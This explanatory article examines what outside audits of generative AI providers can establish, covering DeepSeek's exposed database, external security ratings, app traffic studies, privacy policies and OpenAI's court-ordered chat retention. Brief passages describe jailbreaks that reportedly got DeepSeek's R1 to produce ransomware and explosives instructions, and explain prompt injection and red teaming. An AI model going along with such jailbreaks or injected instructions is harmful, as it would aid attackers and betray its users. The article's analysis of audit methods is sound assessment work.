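# Independent security assessment of generative AI models: what outside audits of data protection and model safety can establish

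## What does a security assessment of a generative AI model examine?

A generative AI model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of existing material to produce text, images or code on request. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. People and businesses type contracts, medical questions and source code into these systems. A security assessment examines whether the provider (the company that develops the model or offers it to users) protects that material, and whether strangers can use the model to cause harm. An assessment is independent when someone other than the provider carries it out.

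Assessors range from security firms that scan the internet for unsecured databases to accountants who inspect a company's records. They use "security", "safety" and "audit" to mean different things, and press coverage tends to confuse these meanings further.

### Three objects under one headline

In late January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in the United States. Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, summarized that week's bad news about it. Kela, a cybercrime intelligence company, had found jailbreaks for DeepSeek's R1 model, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should refuse. The cloud security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to the public, and Italy's data-protection authority had begun to investigate how DeepSeek uses data. The article also covered an "audit" by NewsGuard, which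 rates the reliability of news, but this tested how accurately the chatbot answers questions about current events, not its security.

Wiz's finding concerns the security of the provider's computers. Wiz mapped about 30 internet-facing DeepSeek subdomains and found a database that required no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz warned the company. The exposure did not involve the model, and any company with an online database could have made the same mistake.

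The Italian inquiry concerns how a provider deliberately handles people's data, including how long it keeps chats, who may read them and whether it trains new models on them. Kela examined how the model behaves under misuse or attack. It said that it got R1 to produce ransomware and instructions for making explosives, and called the model "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT. Kela sells security services, and Meyer quotes no success rate, so a reader cannot tell how often the jailbreaks worked.

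The three areas overlap. An open database of chats is a failure of computer security that leads to a failure of data protection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. The US standards agency NIST lists the theft of a user's sensitive data among the possible results, so a weakness in the model's behaviour can cause a data leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, groups stolen data and user privacy under "information security" and treats intentional misuse as a separate risk. When weighing evidence, it helps to separate data theft from user privacy, because an outsider can sometimes detect a weakness that would allow a break-in, but no scan will reveal a company's decision to keep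 chats for five years.

A good result on one object is also weak evidence about the others. When a provider publishes its model for anyone to download, a business that runs its own copy is exposed to the model's weakness to jailbreaks but not to the provider's open database. A user of the provider's own app is exposed to both.

### One promise, four claims

Suppose a provider promises on its website, "We delete chats after 30 days, keep them from other customers, and do not train on them, and our model resists misuse." This promise contains four claims, and the truth of each depends on a different kind of fact.

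1. Deletion. What matters is the state, on the thirty-first day, of every place where a chat can sit: the main database, the logs, the backups, a contractor's copy.
2. Separation from other customers. The relevant facts are how the provider's systems divide one account from another and what happens when a skilled person tries to cross the line.
3. No training on chats. This turns on records of what went into each training run, traced back to where the material came from.
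4. Resistance to misuse. Here one needs the results of attacks on the system as users meet it, by attackers of known skill with a known amount of time.

The deletion and training claims are about data handling, the separation claim is mostly about computer security, and the misuse claim is about the model's behaviour. The misuse claim is the vaguest, because it has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the misuse, the attacker and how low the failure rate must be to count as resistance. Vague claims are common among real providers too. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors seldom verify specific claims, partly because companies are often vague about how well their protections work.

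For all four claims, finding a flaw proves that it exists, but failing to find one proves much less, and how much less depends on the test. Even a spectacular discovery can settle little, as DeepSeek's open database shows. Its log entries began on January 6, 2025, and Wiz went public on January 29. If DeepSeek had promised to delete chats after 30 days, even the entire log could not have shown whether it kept the promise, because no entry was yet 30 days old.

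### The parts of a deployed system

Users interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with filters, instructions, tools, apps and servers, though assessors often speak of testing "the model". The UK government's introductory guide to AI assurance, as summarised by the trade association techUK (2024), lists training data, models, systems and the broader operational context as separate things to assess. A somewhat finer division is useful for security because outsiders can reach only some parts.

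| Part | What it does | What an outsider can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn an input into an output | Outputs only, unless the provider publishes the weights |
| Training data | The material from which the model learned | Nothing directly, though passages sometimes resurface in outputs |
| Harness: standing instructions, tools, memory | Lets the model carry out tasks over many steps | Its effects, and any web page or email that a tool might read |
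| Filters and monitoring | Block or flag harmful requests and answers | Their effect in combination with the model |
| App or website | Carries chats from the user's device to the provider | The program on the device and the traffic it sends |
| Servers, databases and logs | Run the model and store the chats | Whatever faces the internet |
| Staff and procedures | Decide who may read chats and what goes into training | Published policies |

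The word "harness" comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which notes that a model may finish a long task in one harness but not in a simpler one. The playbook asks evaluators to report the exact model, settings, tools, harness and safeguards they tested. This advice is self-interested, since a provider benefits when critics must qualify their results, but it is also correct. A jailbreak that works through a developer's interface may fail in the consumer app, where an extra filter blocks it, and the reverse can also happen.

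Safeguards are particularly hard for outsiders to assess. When a system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a filter that blocked the request before it reached the model. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. If the filter is the only safeguard, a thief who steals the weights gets a model with no protection. An assessor inside the company can ask for a version of the model with its safeguards reduced.

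### Kinds of assessment

"Assessment" is the broadest term. Brundage and colleagues divide it into evaluation, which measures a property of a system or company, and verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. OpenAI uses the terms slightly differently. It calls a single test an evaluation, and the broader judgement, which may also rest on documents and interviews, an assessment. Under either usage, counting successful jailbreak attempts is an evaluation, and checking the provider's storage for chats more than 30 days old is a verification.

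Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. NewsGuard's "audit", which put questions to a chatbot and scored the answers, would count as an evaluation under this definition. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim and Lai, 2026) also separates assurance from audit. Its prototype assurance process includes interviews with each stakeholder group, a matrix for grading the system against best practice, and a report template that borrows from business accounting.

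Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. It is related to the older practice of penetration testing, in which hired experts try, with permission, to break into a company's network or applications. Penetration testers could test the invented provider's separation claim, and red teamers could test its misuse claim. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on red teaming done by members of the public, the main aim of AI red teaming is to cover a system's entire "harm surface", although the practice still lacks a coherent theory. The paper also reports the criticism that in-house red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name.

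Providers like to display certificates and attestation reports. A certificate is an outside body's declaration that an organisation or product meets a published standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security management. An attestation report, such as the SOC 2 reports common in the software business, gives an accountant's opinion on whether a company describes its controls fairly and whether those controls meet stated criteria. A certificate need not involve any test of how a model behaves, and the UK government's portfolio of assurance techniques lists certification, compliance audit and performance testing as separate methods. Brundage and colleagues describe SOC 2 and ISO 27001 as mature and widely adopted, but consider checks on AI-specific risks, such as theft of model weights or adversarial attacks on the model, far less developed. A provider could legitimately hold both documents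 and still offer a model that is vulnerable to a well-known jailbreak.

### Access

How much an assessor can learn also depends on the access the provider grants. With black-box access, the assessor can only enter inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, or its intermediate reasoning. White-box access includes the weights, code and full documentation.

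Authors disagree about where that last category ends. Casper and colleagues reserve "white-box" for access to the model itself, and call access to documentation, source code, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box". The distinction is useful even under the broader definition, because the two kinds of material help answer different questions. With the weights, an assessor can run stronger attacks, or retrain the model slightly to see what dangerous abilities it has but doesn't normally show. The weights don't help to check the deletion claim, which requires access to the storage systems and their logs, and probably a conversation with the engineers who run them.

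*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum. Brundage and colleagues report that providers update models in the middle of an evaluation, and that overloaded services sometimes substitute a weaker model without notice, so a tester's results may be faithful only to a system that customers no longer use. The claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice therefore looks too strong. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit by its access, evidence and methods.

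### Who does the work, and who pays

Some security firms publish findings that nobody commissioned, as Kela and Wiz did, and recover the cost from customers attracted by the publicity. Wiz's post about DeepSeek, for example, ends with an offer of a product demonstration. Other firms work under contract as penetration testers. The provider pays them, usually receives the report in private, and decides how much of it to release.

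Specialist evaluators, many of them non-profits, focus on the behaviour of the most capable models. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund these organisations, and the whole field, including government institutes, probably employed only a few hundred people full-time in January 2026. These evaluators have long depended on what providers choose to show them. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a broader arrangement from November 2026, under which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are to receive material such as source code, training data and access to staff, as each evaluation requires.

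Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The two most active are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year according to Brundage and colleagues, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both have tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. CAISI has also examined models whose makers have no such agreement. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in security as well as in performance and cost. CAISI also has a point of view, since it presented this partly as a question of US national security.

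Data-protection authorities, such as Italy's, are also publicly funded. They examine how personal data is handled, and in the European Union they can legally order a company to hand over information that a security firm or non-profit could only request.

Attestation reports and certificates usually come from accounting and certification firms, which are paid by the companies they examine. These firms see internal records that Kela and Wiz never will, but they also have a financial interest in keeping their clients. Some now sell assurance specifically for AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised what she considers a giant loophole in the White House's accord with AI companies. She runs Schellman, an assessment firm that provides the accredited AI assurance services her article discusses.

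## What can a scan of a provider's internet-facing systems show?

An external rating is a security grade that a rating firm computes for a company from data visible on the internet, without the company's cooperation. This lets rating firms grade companies in bulk, and SecurityScorecard's *Bdbenchmark Security Rating* page advertises ratings for more than 11 million companies. The firms grade a model provider the same way they grade any other business with a website and an email system.

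### From addresses to a grade

A rater begins by working out which computers belong to the company. Every machine on the public internet has a numerical address, and regional registries record which organisation holds which block of addresses. Looking up a company's addresses is sometimes simple. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 study by Liu, Sarabi and colleagues of whether outside data can predict security incidents, found 520 addresses registered to Evernote, a note-taking service. The city of Mansfield, Ohio, was harder because its website ran on the network of Linode, a hosting company. The study could not separate the city's machines from those of Linode's other customers, so it used averages for the whole network. Big corporations are also difficult because they register addresses under several names that look like separate organisations.

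Many AI companies rent their servers from cloud firms, so they probably resemble Mansfield more than Evernote. Tracking a company's domain names as well as its IP addresses reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. ISS STOXX, which sells a cyber risk score, warns that "misattributions can and do occur" and invites companies to check the assets it has assigned to them.

The rater then contacts each address and records which services respond. A reply often includes the software's name and version, which the rater compares with lists of known flaws. A match suggests a flaw but doesn't prove it, because a company can repair a flaw without changing the version number. The rater also checks how the site uses SSL/TLS, the protocol that encrypts its connections with visitors, and looks for services that should not be open to strangers, such as a database or a mail server that will forward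 anybody's messages.

Raters also use evidence from third parties. Several organisations publish daily blacklists of addresses that send spam, host phishing pages or probe other networks, and a company whose addresses keep appearing on them probably has infected machines. Raters also search collections of stolen passwords for accounts that use the company's email domain. A match shows that somebody's password leaked at some point, perhaps from an unrelated shopping site, but the rater cannot find out whether it still gives access to any of the company's systems without breaking in.

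Finally, the rater combines the findings into a number or a letter. It can choose the weights by judgement, for instance by having an open database lower the score more than an expired certificate, or it can fit a statistical model to companies whose breach history it knows, as ISS STOXX does. Two raters with identical findings can therefore give different grades, and a reader who doesn't know the weights cannot tell which findings lowered a grade.

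### Ten model providers and their grades

The best-known use of this method on AI companies is the Business Digital Index from Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site owned by the publisher Mediatech. The index grades companies in seven areas, which Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025) lists as software patching, web application security, email protection, system reputation, hosting, SSL/TLS configuration and breach history. The article gives no weights for them. Alarming grades are good publicity for the index's commercial side, which MadTechMag's *Cybernews Business Digital Index reveals major shortcomings in corporate customer data security* (2024) describes as a way for businesses to assess their own security and get advice.

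By June 2025, Cybernews had applied the index to ten providers of large language models. Five got an A, according to ComplexDiscovery's *AI at Risk*, while OpenAI got a D and Inflection AI, a smaller American company, got an F. American providers averaged 87.5 points out of 100 and Chinese providers averaged 79.5. No Chinese provider got above a C, so DeepSeek, which Tech.co's *Study* names among the ten, must have got a C or lower.

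All ten providers, including the five that got an A, had weaknesses in their SSL/TLS configuration. Business News Wales reports that only AI21 Labs and Anthropic avoided major hosting problems, so at least three of the five A-rated providers had them. Cybernews said that 35% of Perplexity AI's employees and 33% of EleutherAI's used passwords that had already leaked. Cybernews could only have seen passwords that surfaced in leaks, so it is hard to know which employees the percentages are based on.

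The most widely repeated figure was the 1,140 breaches attributed to OpenAI, which Tech.co reported under the headline "OpenAI Has Been Breached More Than 1000 Times". ComplexDiscovery, whose article is itself partly AI-written, explains that most of these incidents were logins that malware had stolen from people's own devices, not break-ins at OpenAI. A popular service will have more customers with infected devices than an obscure one, so the count partly measures how many people use ChatGPT. Breach history is one of the seven areas of the index, so these stolen logins may have contributed to OpenAI's D, but nobody outside Cybernews can tell how much without knowing the weight given to each area.

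Cybernews seems to use the word "breach" just as loosely in a related February 2025 study of 52 popular AI tools. Security Today reports that 36% of the tools had suffered a breach in the previous 30 days. If that meant intruders had entered company servers, about 19 well-known AI services would have been broken into within one month, which is hard to believe.

The letter grades can also mislead, because the index almost certainly gives a D to scores that would earn a C in an American school. In the same study, the average score was 85, yet 41% of the tools got a D or an F and only 33% got an A. On the usual school scale, where an A starts at 90 and a D is below 70, the average would barely reach 85 even if every A were a perfect 100 and every other tool scored at the top of its band. A D is also common. When Cybernews launched the index in 2024, it gave 63% of the companies it had analysed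 worldwide a D or worse.

Neither ComplexDiscovery nor Tech.co quotes a reply from any of the graded providers. Cybernews has since published a much larger ranking of 500 AI companies, but it isn't an update of these scans. Orosa notes in *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100* that the ranking scores public documents and reviews, which makes it more like a certificate than an external rating.

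### Do poor grades predict breaches?

Even a crude grade built from outside data could be useful if companies with bad grades go on to suffer more breaches. Liu and colleagues tested whether such data can predict incidents, using 258 measurements for each organisation. Five described misconfigured systems, such as websites with untrusted security certificates. Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of the organisation's addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. A further 72 summarised how those counts changed, such as how long they stayed high before somebody fixed the problem. The last was the organisation's size.

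The researchers matched these data with more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They trained a classifier on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones, using only measurements from before each incident. It flagged about 90% of the organisations that went on to report an incident and about 10% of those that did not. A stricter setting flagged 88% and 4% respectively.

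Outside data do contain information about future incidents. It is less clear how far this supports an ordinary letter grade, because misconfigurations alone predicted poorly. They were the weakest category the researchers tested separately, although they added a good deal when combined with the rest. The best single category was the 72 summaries, which largely reflect how quickly an organisation reacts to trouble. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and procedures are a good guide to its future because they change slowly. A single snapshot of encryption settings and open services would miss most of this information.

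The researchers say that most of the incidents their classifier was predicting were web-page breaches, and that they left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders. They add that the method isn't aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. A company that holds the weights of a leading model has to worry about such attacks.

Their most eye-catching result is sensitive to the cut-off chosen for the classifier's risk score. A cut-off of 0.85 would have flagged four of the five biggest breaches of 2014. But Home Depot scored 0.85 and Target 0.84, so a slightly higher cut-off would have flagged three and a slightly lower one all five. The study lists the JP Morgan case under Online Tech, a hosting service that the bank used. Two of the researchers also worked at QuadMetrics, a rating firm, though US government agencies supported the study.

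Even if we take the 90% and 10% at face value, a flagged company does not have a 90% chance of a breach. Suppose that 5% of companies suffer one in a given year. Out of 1,000 companies, 50 will have a breach, and the classifier flags 45 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 950, which makes 95 false alarms. Of the 140 flagged companies, 45 will suffer a breach, or about 32%. The answer depends heavily on the starting rate:

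| Assumed share of companies with a breach in a year | Flagged, out of 1,000 | Flagged companies that suffer a breach | Unflagged companies that suffer a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 260 | 69% | 2.7% |

It isn't clear which row fits model providers. Companies keep many incidents quiet, so the true rate is higher than the reported one. In Liu and colleagues' data, reported victims made up far less than 1% of all organisations, and they point out that a classifier that never flagged anyone would have been more than 99% accurate. A rating firm's claim of high accuracy is therefore close to meaningless unless the firm also gives its false positive and false negative rates.

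The rating industry argues that its customers have to judge companies they can't inspect, and that an imperfect measurement is better than none. Yampolskiy (2024), in *How to improve your organization's cyber hygiene score*, calls for quantitative metrics that assess risk continuously. He has a commercial interest in this view because he runs SecurityScorecard, but an annual audit is a poor way to detect a newly exposed server. *Cloudy With a Chance of Breach*, a talk by Karir, Liu and colleagues on the same research, identifies the natural users as companies checking their suppliers or their own exposure, and insurers setting premiums.

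This defence seems right for an insurer, which covers thousands of companies. Raising the estimated chance of a breach from 5% to 32% for some of them is worth a lot of money, even though most of the flagged companies will not have one. A hospital, by contrast, is choosing one AI provider. It can use a bad grade as a reason to ask questions, but about two times in three (on the 5% assumption) the flagged provider would have had no breach that year.

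All of this assumes that a commercial grade works as well as the research classifier, which each rating firm has to show for its own product. The US Chamber of Commerce published principles for fair security ratings in 2017. They say that firms should explain their methods, let companies dispute their ratings, validate their models and keep commercial relationships from affecting grades. The asset review at ISS STOXX is an example of the dispute process. For the Business Digital Index, the most useful evidence would be a table of how many companies with each grade later suffered a breach, with a definition of "breach" that excludes customers' stolen passwords.

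### What a direct discovery proves

Wiz found the open DeepSeek database by starting with the same kind of data that a security rating uses. Most of the subdomains it mapped looked harmless and hosted things like the chatbot's interface, a status page and developer documentation. Wiz then checked network ports beyond the standard ones for web traffic and found the database within minutes. Anyone who connected could run commands on it. Wiz listed the contents and looked at the logs, but says it went no further, for ethical reasons.

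Unlike a letter grade, this finding doesn't depend on weights or a base rate, because Wiz showed that a specific database was exposed and what it contained. Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had found the database first. Nor did it show that DeepSeek's security was worse than that of providers Wiz hadn't examined, because a company that attracts sudden attention also attracts more people looking for its mistakes.

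Later in 2025, Wiz searched more broadly, which at least partly addresses the problem of looking at only one company. Its *Exposure Report* covers the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI start-ups, except for a few with no presence on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Wiz looked for secrets, the keys and passwords that let one program use another, and found what it calls verified leaks at 65% of the companies, or about 30. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) reported the result that November.

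An ordinary external rating would have missed many of these secrets. Wiz searched old versions of code, deleted copies, and the personal accounts of people it had identified as employees. One company with a leak had no public code of its own, only 14 members on GitHub, so an address-based scan would have had nothing to examine there.

It is harder to tell how serious the leaks were. In the worst case Wiz describes, one key gave access to about 1,000 private models, and other keys belonging to employees of the same company exposed training data. Wiz does not name the company, which had not given permission to be named. Wiz says only that "some" of the 30 or so leaks could have exposed training data or private models, without giving a number. The 65% therefore shows that careless handling of keys is common among AI start-ups, but not how many of them exposed customers' chats. A customer also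 can't use the figure to choose between the companies, because Wiz reports it for the whole group.

Wiz sells tools for this kind of problem and began with the hypothesis that any AI company with a large enough GitHub footprint "DEFINITELY" has exposed secrets, but it did publish a counterexample, a company with 60 public code repositories and no leak that it could find. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company concerned or got no response, whereas LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. The speed of cleanup mattered a lot in the predictions of Liu and colleagues, so a provider's reaction to a warning may be a better sign of its security than the leak itself.

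### Beyond the reach of a scan

A scan of a provider's public addresses cannot detect access rules inside the company. An external rater would give the same grade to two providers with identical, well-maintained servers, even if one let any employee open any customer's chats and the other allowed only a few people to do so, with a manager's approval and a permanent record of each visit. The same limit applies to how a provider stores its model weights. An outsider might learn something about that if a key leaks, as in Wiz's worst case, but if no key leaks, the outsider still cannot tell who inside the company can copy the files.

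A provider also depends on software and suppliers that a scan of its own servers won't cover. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an attack through LiteLLM, a component that companies use to connect their software to AI models. The attack exposed customer data and AI training data at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. The same entry covers a leak of Anthropic's source code that involved no hacking, and neither incident involved an old server or a weak password on a public login page.

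Some weaknesses lie in the design of the service. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) describes one in the developer interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which return some of a model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form. Researchers found that they could get weaker models to reveal the contents, including passwords and keys, and that public logs already held thousands of private items. The summary is AI-generated, so its details should be treated with some caution. But a rater who tested only how these companies encrypt their connections could have missed the weakness, which lay in what the models would do with the encrypted material.

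A scan does not assess how models behave or how a provider chooses to handle data. None of the seven areas of the Business Digital Index involves prompting a model or finding out how long a provider keeps chats.

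## What can outsiders learn about how a provider handles users' data?

An outsider can learn more by installing a provider's app than by scanning its servers, because the app runs on a device the outsider controls. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot app on her phone about a medical diagnosis. The app combines her question with details of her phone and account, encrypts the result and sends it to the provider's servers. It may also contact other companies, such as one that records crashes or counts clicks. A researcher who repeats this on his own phone can usually read all these messages, including the encrypted ones.

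An outsider inspecting a phone's traffic can follow a user's question only as far as the provider's first server. That server decrypts the question, passes it to the model, and probably saves a copy so that the user can reopen the chat later. More copies may go to logs, backups, a contractor or training data for future models. The outsider can't see any of these steps because only the answer comes back to the phone.

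### How researchers examine an app

Researchers can learn a good deal about an app without running it. Free tools turn most of an app's packaged code back into a form programmers can read. Researchers search this code for the addresses the app can contact, secret keys the developers left inside, and trackers, which are ready-made components from other companies that collect data about users. The package also lists the permissions the app can request, such as access to the phone's location. A permission or tracker only shows what the app can do, since some of the code may never run.

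The next step is to run the app and intercept its traffic. The researcher routes the phone's connection through a program called a proxy and makes the phone trust it, so that the app encrypts its messages for the proxy instead of the real server. The proxy decrypts and records each message before passing it on. Some apps will not connect through a proxy, so the researcher has to alter them while they run. Interception shows what the app sent, but only for that version, account and country on the day of the test.

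Privacy policies are the easiest source to study. A company can get into legal trouble for breaking its policy, so the policy is some evidence of how the company handles data. But companies also write policies to keep their options open, so a clause that permits collecting a type of data doesn't show that the company collects it.

### Three studies of DeepSeek

In early 2025, three security firms applied these methods to DeepSeek. NowSecure (2025), which sells app testing to businesses, ran the iPhone app on real devices. DeepSeek had switched off Apple's protection against sending sensitive data over unencrypted connections for the whole app. On first launch, the app sent some unencrypted registration and device data, including the phone's language and operating system. Anyone who controlled part of the network could have read or changed this data.

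NowSecure also found that DeepSeek's app used an outdated encryption method with the key written into the app, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. The researchers traced the encryption as the app ran and found that it protected a user ID. They also recovered a username and password from the phone's storage, although an attacker would probably need physical access to the unlocked phone to do the same.

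These mistakes are careless, but narrower than the coverage suggested. NowSecure warns in its summary that companies could expose "prompt data", but the addresses it lists for sending and fetching chats all use encrypted connections. The unencrypted requests it documents were for configuring the app and profiling the device. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *DeepSeek AI App Exposes Unencrypted User Data, Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* (2025) lists chats among the data sent without encryption, which NowSecure's evidence doesn't support.

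SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek* covers version 1.0.8 of the Android app. The firm took the app apart and ran it on a simulated phone, where the analyst had to work around the app's attempts to detect analysis and shut itself down. The firm found outdated encryption, keys left in the code, and code that might let an attacker tamper with the app's database.

Some of SecurityScorecard's severity ratings are questionable. It rates as high-risk a command that only checks whether a file exists, and its sample of code with a hard-coded key contains the placeholder text "hardcoded_key". Such samples don't show how serious the flaws were in DeepSeek's actual code. Despite its alarming tone, the report concludes that the app showed no overtly malicious behaviour and stayed within its permissions.

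Both firms found that the apps communicate with Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. SecurityScorecard also found ByteDance components that record the app's performance and can change its settings remotely. But KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that NowSecure could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting cloud services or sharing data with ByteDance more widely. The traffic leaving the phone would look the same either way.

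A server's location doesn't show much about who can access the data either. NowSecure traced one Volcengine address to Level 3, an American network company, and pointed out that a Chinese company can still access data on a server in the United States. SecurityScorecard reported that the same Volcengine domain and two others led to networks of the state-owned carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. Both findings could be right, because a domain can lead to different machines for different visitors.

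SecurityScorecard may also have misread at least one address. It explains how it decoded a four-number address captured from the app. Swapping the two numbers in each half gives exactly the address that NowSecure traced to Level 3, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The third firm, Feroot, examined the login page of DeepSeek's website. According to Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile*, Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, used AI software to decipher parts of the code and found a link to the online registry of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company barred from operating in the US. The Associated Press asked two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, to check this finding. *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that they confirmed the link, but neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile during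 test logins in North America. Reardon thought the link was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. It could have an ordinary explanation, such as a login option for China Mobile's customers, but the code alone can't confirm this.

Tsarynny, in *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom*, claimed only that the code "could potentially" send login information to China Mobile. By April 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), a committee of the US House of Representatives was asserting that DeepSeek channels American users' information directly to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. Unless the committee had evidence of its own, it was presenting a possible transfer as an established one.

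None of these studies includes the same tests on ChatGPT or another rival, so they cannot show that DeepSeek was unusually bad. NowSecure notes that many apps collect data similarly. The hard-coded keys are the best-supported finding, since two firms found them independently in two different apps.

### Comparing chatbots by their terms

Comparisons of several providers mostly rely on privacy policies, which are public and take little effort to read. Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some keep chats indefinitely. That year Incogni, which sells a service for removing personal data from the internet, ranked nine chatbots on privacy, with Mistral's Le Chat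 first and Meta AI last.

Such comparisons help people choose a chatbot, because default settings and opt-outs differ and users can act on the differences. They are much weaker evidence of what happens to data on the servers. A company that describes its practices frankly can score worse than one that does the same things but describes them vaguely.

DeepSeek's privacy policy listed data the company says it never collected and omitted a transfer it did make. SecurityScorecard lists the collection of users' "keystroke patterns" among its key findings, but it took this from the policy, not from the app's traffic. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek later told South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) that it had never gathered this data. DeepSeek said it had included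 the clause while still designing the service and had since removed it. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this account. DeepSeek had also failed to disclose that it was sending the text of users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate.

DeepSeek changed its policy under pressure from regulators. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, found that the December 2025 version states more clearly that the company stores data in China and uses personal data to train its models. European users still had no clear way to opt out of training, beyond a general right to object. A comparison of companies' policies therefore goes out of date when any of them rewrites its terms.

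### Promises that leave no trace on the phone

Outsiders cannot observe whether a provider keeps some of its most important promises about user data. When a user deletes a chat, for example, it disappears from her screen whether the provider erased every copy, only marked the chat as hidden, or deleted it in good faith but missed a backup.

Outsiders cannot detect staff access to chats by examining a customer's phone or scanning the provider's servers. An employee who opens a chat reads a copy on the company's systems, and the customer's app receives no message about it.

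Outsiders can partly test whether a provider keeps its customers' data separate. A researcher can open two accounts and try to read one from the other, which would prove a flaw if it worked. A failed attempt is only weak evidence of separation, because such leaks often depend on rare timing. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, which they noticed by accident. OpenAI later said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The users who saw the titles could not have known that payment details were involved, or worked out how many subscribers were affected.

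Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, so outsiders may be able to tell that a provider trained on users' chats. But a model can also learn from a chat without repeating it recognisably, so a user who doesn't find her words in the next model's output learns almost nothing about whether the provider trained on them. Researchers are developing hardware that could prove how a server handled data, but an ordinary phone app doesn't give users this proof.

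Users can observe little of how a provider handles their data, as a court case showed in 2025. OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI then had to keep most consumers' deleted chats, while the delete button in the app worked as before. Business customers on its Enterprise plan, and those with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing, were exempt.

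OpenAI's obligation to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and the company went back to its normal deletion schedule. It kept some data from the months when the court order was in force. No study of the app or its traffic could have detected when OpenAI stopped deleting chats on its normal schedule or when it resumed. Users could find out because court orders are usually public and OpenAI announced what it was doing.

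The order did not establish whether OpenAI's deletion had worked properly before. The judge wanted to preserve evidence for the publishers' copyright claims, and nobody asked the court to audit OpenAI's storage. The publishers later won access to 20 million chats with identifying details removed, far more than any outside researcher could obtain. The chats would help them study what ChatGPT had produced, but would not help them find out who at OpenAI had read the chats.

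A leak such as DeepSeek's exposed database gives outsiders a brief view of the provider's servers and can show that the provider broke a promise, but outsiders can't choose when a leak happens or which part of the system it exposes.

### What authorities could find out

South Korea's PIPC largely answered the question about ByteDance that the app studies had left open. It began an inquiry at the end of January 2025, soon after DeepSeek entered the Korean market, and DeepSeek voluntarily suspended new downloads on February 15. In April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers. One of the Chinese companies, the ByteDance affiliate Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the full text of prompts as well as device data.

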